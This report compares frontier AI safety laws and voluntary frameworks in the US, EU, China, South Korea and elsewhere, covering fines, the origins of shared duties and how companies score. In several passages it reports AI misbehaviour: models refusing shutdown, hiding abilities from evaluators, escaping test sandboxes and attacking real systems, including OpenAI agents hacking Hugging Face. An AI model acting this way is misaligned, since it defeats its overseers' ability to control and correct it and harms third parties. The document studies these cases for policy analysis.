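The table shows the largest civil fine under each rule for a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion that breaks one duty for the first time and takes 30 days to fix the breach. The figures assume a single violation, except where the law counts each day separately.

| Rule | Maximum | For this company |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
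| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $1 million per violation per day | $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | $300 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million |
| White House Accord | None | None |

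The company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the state fines would matter mainly for the publicity. A state could increase the total by counting several violations, but the statutes don't explain how to count them. The maximum European fine equals 11 days of the company's turnover. Anyone who willfully broke a federal emergency order could also go to prison for up to ten years, and executives might take that more seriously than any of these fines.

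New York and California both considered heavier fines. The RAISE Act of June 2025 allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 based its largest fines on the cost of the computing power used in training. They could reach 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $50 million and then $150 million.

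The European fines are the largest in force, but the Commission has had the power to impose them for only four months. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A contested case could also take years. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and did not fine it until December 2025.

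## Whether the agreement extends beyond the United States and the European Union

CSIS compared American texts, the EU Code and the Seoul commitments, so the consensus it found is weak evidence of agreement in the rest of the world. China matters most here because its developers build very capable models and publish many of them with open weights. South Korea has a statute with its own compute threshold. Most other governments rely on voluntary guidance or existing laws.

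### China's list of risks

TC260, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework and has revised it every September since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, guides this work.

The first version of the framework already addressed loss of control. It said nobody could rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The second version dealt with weapons in more detail. It warned that terrorists might use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The drafters proposed keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training and equipping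 AI systems with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), goes further and describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. The last case closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face, although the framework names no company. It also calls for research into agreed norms on catastrophic AI risk, which implies that TC260 doesn't think such norms exist yet.

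All three subjects on California's list (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) therefore appear in Chinese guidance. But the guidance also covers invented facts, biased algorithms, badly labelled training data and much else. TC260 even lists foreign export controls that cut off chip supplies as a safety risk. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean opinion piece, points out that the list also includes unlawful information that threatens the state's ideology. An American negotiator could accept the passage on pathogens but could hardly accept the one on export controls.

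The framework is not binding. In a state television interview, law professor Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies, according to a transcript on the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Sheehan and Singer compare it to NIST's framework but expect Chinese officials to turn theirs into binding standards much faster. There is some evidence for this, since TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after the first version and began recruiting organisations to write a standard on grading risks ten days after the second. The second version grades risks on five levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

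### What Chinese law requires

Chinese law is stricter than any of the three American state laws in requiring a security assessment before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models and pass this assessment. They must show, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate and is adequately reliable.

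Suppose a Chinese developer trains the model from the earlier example, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the developer offers the model to the Chinese public as a chatbot, the developer has to register it and pass the assessment. A chatbot a thousandth of the size would face the same procedure, because the rules contain no compute threshold. But these rules do not apply if the developer uses the large model only for its own research, whereas California's law covers internal use.

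The assessment also mostly covers harms that are not catastrophic. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's current measures mainly target content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators start requiring tests for catastrophic risk and make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks. CSIS found both duties in all nine of its texts, but the recommendation implies that Chinese law does not yet impose them.

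A national standard in effect since November 2025 sets the criteria for the assessment and covers 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination and violations of individual rights. The standard is recommended, not mandatory. In *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), CSET's English version of the standard, the translators doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how fast they release models.

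Chinese regulations also require incident reporting, according to Zhang and colleagues. But the most detailed scheme for handling AI incidents is in another TC260 guidance document. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers the process from preparation to recovery. Some of these incidents, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, could be catastrophic, but many are not.

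China's rules on AI agents are moving closer to the American and European concern with loss of control. In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued a joint policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to get better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. Reuters calls the policy both rules and guidelines, so it may have less force than a statute. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, another version of the Reuters report. If the final standard set a testable requirement, such as a maximum time for stopping a misbehaving agent, China would require a level of safety on a subject where the American states require only a description.

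The shared phrase "loss of control" may still have different meanings. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a university research centre in Beijing, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. In general use, the term can mean that humans can no longer manage a system, or that a system fails to work according to its rules or as people want.

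In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. China's computer emergency response centre warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete a user's emails and production data, and regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises. An agent that deletes emails by mistake is out of control in the broader Chinese sense, but not under the EU Code as long as people can still reliably switch it off, and the harm would be far too small to qualify under California's law. The case shows that Chinese regulators can restrict a system quickly without a law on frontier models.

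### What Chinese companies have promised

The closest Chinese counterparts to a Western safety framework are voluntary. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety group, published a model framework for other developers to adopt. Crossing one of its "yellow lines" calls for stronger protection and more oversight, while crossing a "red line" can stop a model's release or further development. A model crosses one of the red lines for biology if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. California requires developers to explain their thresholds and mitigations in much the same kind of document.

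Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. A revised version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

There is less evidence of what Chinese developers do than of what they have promised. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. They also cite a study of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents that found that American labs define dangerous capabilities and test for them, while Chinese labs acknowledge the practice but have not adopted it systematically. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication without publishing the results.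 Unpublished tests can still make a model safer, so these findings are better evidence about transparency than about safety.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, is the best evidence that duties on frontier AI have spread beyond the US and the EU. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more than a set amount of compute. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

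The act's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in the American laws. It narrows the group further based on how advanced a system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. At least when the act took effect, these criteria made the provision more relevant to large foreign developers than to most Korean ones.

Like EU law, the Korean act directly requires companies to assess and reduce risk, but it does not require them to publish a framework, and it has no list of catastrophic harms. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). California's maximum for a single violation is about 50 times higher. The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

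An OhmyNews opinion piece says that South Korea regulates AI by where people use it, the United States by how powerful the model is, and China by what the AI does. This fairly summarizes the Korean act's rules on high-impact AI but leaves out Article 32. The piece also reports that companies had asked the ministry only about ten times whether their systems counted as high-impact, so even those rules have had little practical use so far.

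### Countries without binding frontier rules

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is meant mainly to promote AI. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government may investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but the act sets no penalties. Separate voluntary guidelines direct developers of advanced models to the G7's code of conduct.

The British government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill as of September 2026. Its AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced public testers of frontier models, examines many of them before release with the developers' agreement. The institute also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which bypassed its testing sandbox in August 2026, according to The Straits Times. If the institute finds that a model is dangerous, Britain has no frontier law under which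 it could stop the release.

India's November 2025 guidelines rely mainly on existing law. Singapore has published voluntary frameworks for generative AI and for AI agents. Canada's broad AI bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, leaving a voluntary 2023 code for advanced generative systems.

Brazil came closer to binding rules in December 2024, when its Senate passed a bill that would cover high-risk uses and require developers of general-purpose systems that pose systemic risk to assess and reduce foreseeable harm. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies. It treats fundamental rights as a central concern and resembles the EU's AI Act much more than California's law.

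| Country | Closest thing to a frontier rule | Legal force | Main harms | Recurring duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Assessment before public release; draft standard on agents | Binding; the standard is still a draft | Content, discrimination, security; loss of control in the policy on agents | Assess risk; report incidents |
| South Korea | Article 32 of the AI Basic Act | Binding, with small fines | Risks to life, safety and basic rights | Assess and reduce risk; monitor incidents |
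| Japan | AI Promotion Act; business guidelines | Act without penalties; voluntary guidelines | Broad | Voluntary only |
| United Kingdom | Testing by the AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Mainly severe risks | None |
| India | Governance guidelines | Voluntary | Broad | Voluntary only |
| Singapore | Frameworks for generative AI and agents | Voluntary | Broad | Voluntary only |
| Brazil | Senate bill of 2024 | None as a bill | Fundamental rights and systemic risk | Would require assessing and reducing risk |
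| Canada | Code of 2023 | Voluntary | Broad | Voluntary only |

### International statements and international duties

Governments have agreed on much more in declarations than in law. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. The signatories included China, India, Brazil and the United States. The declaration does not require developers to do anything.

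The summit that produced the declaration also led to the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Their list of nominators, which may be incomplete, includes every country in the table but not the United States. The panel advises only on science, and the report does not endorse any policy. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management is still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn parts of it into law.

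India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the report's forewords. He commends thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises certain safeguards if its model reaches a certain ability. These are the main parts of an American or European safety framework, but India does not require any developer to have one. Vaishnaw also ties safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. That month India hosted the next summit, which it called the AI Impact Summit. The summit created no binding duties for developers either.

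The G7's Hiroshima Process comes closest to an international list of duties. Its code of conduct of October 2023 calls on developers of advanced AI to assess and reduce risks, disclose how they manage them, share information about incidents and protect model weights. That covers most of what later became law in California. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has run a reporting framework for the code, in which companies publicly answer a common set of questions. Japan and Canada belong to the G7, so agreement on these duties extends beyond the United States and the European Union, but both the code and the reporting are voluntary.

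The international network of AI safety institutes works on ways to make model tests comparable. Its ten founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Common tests could eventually help laws require the same level of safety, since an identical limit on a dangerous capability can be stricter in one country than in another if they measure the capability differently. The network cannot require companies to run these tests.

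The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The panel can assess evidence and the dialogue can compare policies, but neither can impose a duty. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that, according to a foreign ministry spokesman, China supports giving the UN the main role in global AI governance.

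After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a line of communication with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An opinion piece in OhmyNews describes the talks as having reached the design of safety indicators and verification procedures, but that is thin evidence. An incident line could be very useful if, say, an American company's agents attacked a Chinese hospital. But the line would connect governments, so the company would have to tell its own government first.

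### Who had no part in it

China's government was not in the G7 or among the founders of the institutes' network, and it did not help write the EU Code or the American laws. In September 2026 the state newspaper *China Daily* dismissed a call by American AI executives for a coordinated slowdown and wrote that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a third version of the Reuters report. The point is correct, although the newspaper has an obvious interest in making it.

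Most African and Latin American countries have had even less influence. The network's founders included only one African country, Kenya, and no Latin American country. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America use AI, compared with more than half in some other countries. A government where few people use AI may care more about getting access to it than about a developer's framework for pathogens. Its people would still be exposed to an engineered pandemic, and they would have had no say in how much risk was acceptable.

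### A global core or a transatlantic one

Zhang and colleagues make the best case that a global core exists in outline. They argue that Chinese guidance, the EU Code, American state laws and company frameworks identify much the same dangers, and that all favour assessing risk early and responding in proportion. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

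Most of this evidence shows only that the texts address the same subject. China has binding duties, but it wrote them mainly for other harms, and its guidance on catastrophic harm is not binding. Of the eight countries in the table, only South Korea clearly imposes a binding duty to assess and reduce the risks of models above a compute threshold. If only binding duties of this kind count, the evidence suggests that the common core extends beyond the United States and the European Union only to South Korea, although other countries use similar vocabulary.

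Adding South Korea also makes the core smaller. The only duty clearly present in all the American and European rules was writing and following a safety framework, and the Korean act does not penalise a company for breaking its framework. On a strict reading, then, none of CSIS's four duties is common to all three regions, although assessment and mitigation are on the looser reading.

A core limited to a few jurisdictions can still affect developers elsewhere. If Moonshot offers a sufficiently large model in the EU, the AI Act applies to it, and California's law has no exception for foreign companies. But enforcement would be limited. The European Commission could restrict the sale of such a model in Europe, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, and California's attorney general would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

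## Where the shared requirements came from and whether companies follow them

The US states took their threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required companies training models above that threshold to report to the federal government how they secured the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. The threshold was a placeholder until the Commerce Department set its own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws still use the number. SB 53 also keeps the order's wording, "integer or floating-point operations" (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

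Safety frameworks began as company documents. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three used if-then commitments, which tie safeguards to a model's abilities.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Days after Google DeepMind's framework appeared, companies at the Seoul summit made similar promises together. The 20 eventual signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu. They promised to:

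- assess a model's risks before and during training and before deployment;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced;
- explain how they would keep risks within those thresholds, and what they would do if a model reached one;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds;
- publish a framework covering all this before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

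Most of these promises, and some of their wording, recur in the ten matters that SB 53 requires a framework to describe. The signatories said they would protect "unreleased model weights", a phrase from commitments the White House negotiated with companies in July 2023. SB 53 and New York's law both use the same phrase.

None of the three states wrote the most demanding promise into law. New York came closest with its June 2025 ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the 2026 amendment removed that ban.

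The EU Code and the California report also had people in common. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency during the same months. Yoshua Bengio chaired another of the Code's groups and led the international report whose classification of evidence the Californian experts followed. Bommasani's group dealt with documentation rather than safety frameworks, so this overlap explains the similarities on transparency more than those on catastrophic risk.

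### Three explanations for the likeness

The rules could be similar because other governments adopted EU rules (which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect), because legislatures copied each other, or because each government required what companies were already doing. We would expect the texts to look different under each explanation.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the texts contain |
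|---|---|---|
| Export of EU rules | Features that appeared first in EU law | No 10^25 threshold, systemic risk or fundamental rights in the state laws |
| Copying between legislatures | The same wording, including its oddities | New York's list for frameworks, almost identical to California's |
| Codifying company practice | Duties that companies already performed, and few that they resisted | Frameworks, thresholds and weight security; no shutdown duty |

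The dates are also evidence against a European origin for the American duties. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). That was before the EU enacted the AI Act and more than a year before the Code appeared, and SB 1047 already required a written safety protocol. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents may show European influence, since the Code has the same deadline and SB 1047 had used 72 hours, but one shared round number is weak evidence.

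EU rules might also work indirectly, by making companies that already comply in Europe less hostile to similar laws elsewhere. OpenAI is a poor example. It signed the Code in 2025 but did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. European influence is more plausible in South Korea, whose direct duty to assess and reduce risk is closer to the AI Act than to SB 53, although its threshold is American.

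Copying clearly explains why the state laws match, down to the ambiguous "unreleased", but it doesn't explain where California got its list.

Company practice better explains where the shared requirements came from. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, though not all of them reported enough. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would formalize what Anthropic and other developers already did.

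According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. New York's bill included such a duty from the start, but legislators removed it after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

The laws do more than codify what companies had already promised or were already doing. Companies had not promised in Seoul to report incidents to a state agency or to let employees sue over retaliation, and Illinois will require a yearly audit that few developers were already buying. The California report recommended incident reporting and whistleblower protection, both long established in other industries. The framework duty probably came from company practice and much of the rest from ordinary regulation, with the states then copying one another.

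Drafting records would be better evidence, because they could show whose text a legislator's staff worked from. A legislature that adopted the same duties despite having little contact with California or the large developers would also be a useful case. So would a company practice that spread after the laws passed, because one could see whether the laws then changed to match it. The White House Accord may provide an example of this. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* finds that the accord's promises go little further than what frontier developers had already committed to, and the accord itself anticipates that governments may turn them into law.

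### How much the agreement is worth

Rules with common authors are weak evidence that anyone has independently found them sensible. Suppose a duty is useless, but a legislature considering it independently has a 50% chance of adopting it anyway. Three independent legislatures would all adopt it only one time in eight. If two of them always copy the first, all three will adopt it half the time, so adoption by three states is no stronger evidence for the duty than adoption by one.

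New York shortened California's deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added an audit. Legislators in both states evidently read the text with some care, so the parts they left unchanged are slightly better evidence than the example implies. The similarity between the American laws and the EU Code is stronger evidence than the similarity among the state laws, because the drafting processes were largely separate, but it still comes partly from shared experts and the same company frameworks.

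The duties may still be good ones, since companies may have adopted frameworks because they work. Finding out requires looking at what companies do with them.

### Who signed the EU Code

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta declined, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No major Chinese developer was on the European Commission's first list of signatories.

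Companies that sign make a promise to the AI Office, and much of the resulting information is confidential. The Commission can check whether they keep that promise, but outsiders mostly have to judge by what the companies choose to publish.

### How company frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Stelling, Murray and their colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies' risk management.

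One criterion was whether a company set a pair of measurable limits. A company might say, for example, that if a model answers more than 80% of a set of pathogen questions correctly, its filters must block at least 99.9% of dangerous requests. The company should also explain why meeting the second limit keeps the remaining risk acceptable, and commit to pausing if it can't meet that limit.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best-scoring company on every criterion.

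| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The peer ceiling is more useful than the median. AI companies could reasonably object to being compared with nuclear power because their industry is young, but they can less easily object to being compared with each other. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow methods from other industries without waiting for new science. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive in charge of risk.

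Companies were weakest in areas that bear directly on catastrophic harm. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified, and their plans for loss of control mostly described research still to be done.

SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework, but many companies wrote in theirs that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development. A company that wrote this doesn't break its framework by continuing development.

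The study has limits, some of which are noted in its discussion of method. It grades documents, so a careful company with a short document scores badly, and it measures whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. SaferAI also helped develop the standard behind the criteria. The companies wrote these frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the scores provide a baseline and don't measure the law's results.

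Stelling and colleagues counted 12 companies with published frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 Seoul signatories still had not published one about ten months after the deadline they had accepted.

### Other scorecards

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies on more than their frameworks. An independent panel of experts scored them on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. No company got above a D+ on "existential safety", which concerns plans for controlling much more powerful systems. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Meta moved up to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed.

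Whether a company signed the EU Code is a poor guide to its grade. Mistral signed and failed, while Meta refused and came fourth. But under the Code, companies send their full frameworks to the AI Office, not to the public, so a company could have a good framework that the panel never saw.

The grades also depend on whether companies cooperate. For the previous edition, the panel used public material and a survey that only five of eight companies answered, according to Fortune (2025). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. Another reason for some caution is that the institute is an advocacy group that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, and it publishes the index partly to pressure companies. However, SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first using a different method.

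A third measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures only what companies disclose. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies, such as DeepSeek and xAI. Signatories of the EU Code tended to score slightly higher, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

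### Promises withdrawn

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. The clearest case is Anthropic, whose revised Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause development for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

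All four companies had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds, and the promise had no exception for competition. A threshold that moves whenever a rival catches up does not limit a company much, though the company could defend the move by saying that the commitments allow it to set its own thresholds.

Anthropic weakened its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law may have encouraged the change. Making a promise enforceable gives a company a reason to promise less, and SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. But Stelling and colleagues had already found weakened commitments in 2025, before the law applied, and competition is enough to explain them.

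SB 53 may not have required Anthropic to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If a court accepted that distinction, Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause without changing its duties in California.

### The first test of SB 53

The first public accusation under the law came in February 2026 and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model that the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

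OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that this model did not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also said it had no definitive test for such autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

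The dispute shows how much the law depends on how companies word their frameworks. A company gains from ambiguous wording if it can interpret that wording in its own favour when it releases a model, but it has a reason to be precise if a court will read the framework as an ordinary reader would. No court has said which approach is right. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 has become public.

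OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the attack serious enough to trigger SB 53's reporting duty. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap in coverage partly to the law's exception for evaluations, but the stronger reason is probably that nobody was killed or injured.

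Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, on November 16. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also claims that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only after a death or injury, so OpenAI could lawfully have kept most of these incidents from Cal OES.

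An OpenAI spokesperson objected that California's suit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit's allegations remain unproven.

Misleading the public and ignoring one's own safety policies are close to what SB 53 forbids, so it is striking that Bonta chose older laws. He most likely chose them for their remedies. He wants a court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits, while SB 53 mainly provides for fines of up to $1 million. A breach of SB 53 might also count as an unlawful business practice under the unfair competition law, so SB 53 could still play some part in the case.

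There is little evidence that SB 53 has made companies behave more safely. It has made some of their promises legally binding and given critics a text to hold them to, as the Codex dispute shows. It may also have had effects that only Cal OES can see. Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge the law. In July he told KQED that it was still strong, but by September, according to Pho, he thought California should have kept his original draft.

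In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web noted that the legislature had only days left in its session. On September 16, OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing such incidents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. If California later requires other developers to do the same, it will again have required something a company had already started doing.

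## Arguments for and against one common set of requirements

The existing rules are similar mostly because legislatures copied each other and wrote into law what companies already did. Governments could go further and agree on one set of requirements, so that a developer would have the same definitions, duties and deadlines wherever it sold its models. Supporters argue that this would save money, protect countries from each other's weak laws and let regulators compare what they learn. Opponents argue that nobody yet knows which requirements work, and that a mistake in a common rule would affect every country that adopted it.

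### What duplicated rules cost

A company that reports the same theft to five authorities repeats much of the paperwork, and the later reports may not make anyone safer. Bommasani and colleagues consider harmonization across jurisdictions critical to reducing the burden on developers, though they also want states to try new policies.

The best-known figure in this debate comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade group CCIA. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Wagener estimated that the US federal budget would gain about $600 billion through 2035 if federal law displaced state AI laws. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to the news site CFO Dive.

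The figure is a gain to the federal budget, not a compliance cost, and it has two parts. The first is $39 billion from more productive contractors. Federal agencies will spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. Wagener assumed that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that uniform rules would raise its use among these contractors by 20%, then multiplied the two to get a 3% improvement. The other $561 billion is tax revenue. Wagener took a forecast from Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and assumed that the government would collect 17.3% of the extra output.

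The tax calculation attributes all the growth that Penn Wharton expects from AI to preemption, so it assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if state laws stayed in force. If preemption instead raised AI's contribution by 20%, as Wagener assumed for the contractors, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had estimated the total gain at no more than $269 billion. Broadband Breakfast notes that the later figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

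Even a sound estimate of this kind would be of little use for judging frontier rules, because it covers all state AI laws. Wagener took his count of 131 enacted laws from a list last updated on July 10, 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier law. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under its AI Act. But that act dealt with discrimination, and Colorado repealed it before it took effect.

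Duplicated frontier rules probably cost far less than $600 billion, because so few companies have to follow them. If eight developers each spent $10 million a year on duplicated work (an invented figure), the total over ten years would be $800 million, or about 0.13% of $600 billion.

Some of the extra work is also useful. The money spent on an Illinois audit pays for someone to check promises that California leaves unchecked. Contradictory laws would be worse than duplicated ones, since no company could obey both. For example, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, says in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that some state laws make websites verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. The frontier rules have no obvious conflict of that kind.

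### Weak rules elsewhere

A virus engineered with the help of an AI model can cross borders, so a country with strict rules can still suffer from a model built under lax ones. Economists call protection against such harm a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they pay. *Extraterritorial Financial Regulation*, by the Columbia law professor John Coffee, applies the idea to financial crises. Coffee argues that every country wants a stable financial system, but that many would prefer others to pay for it and some can profit by hosting risky business. His main example is AIG, an American insurer that took on enormous risks through an unregulated British subsidiary. When AIG came close to collapse in 2008, the US government had to rescue it with $182.5 billion in loans.

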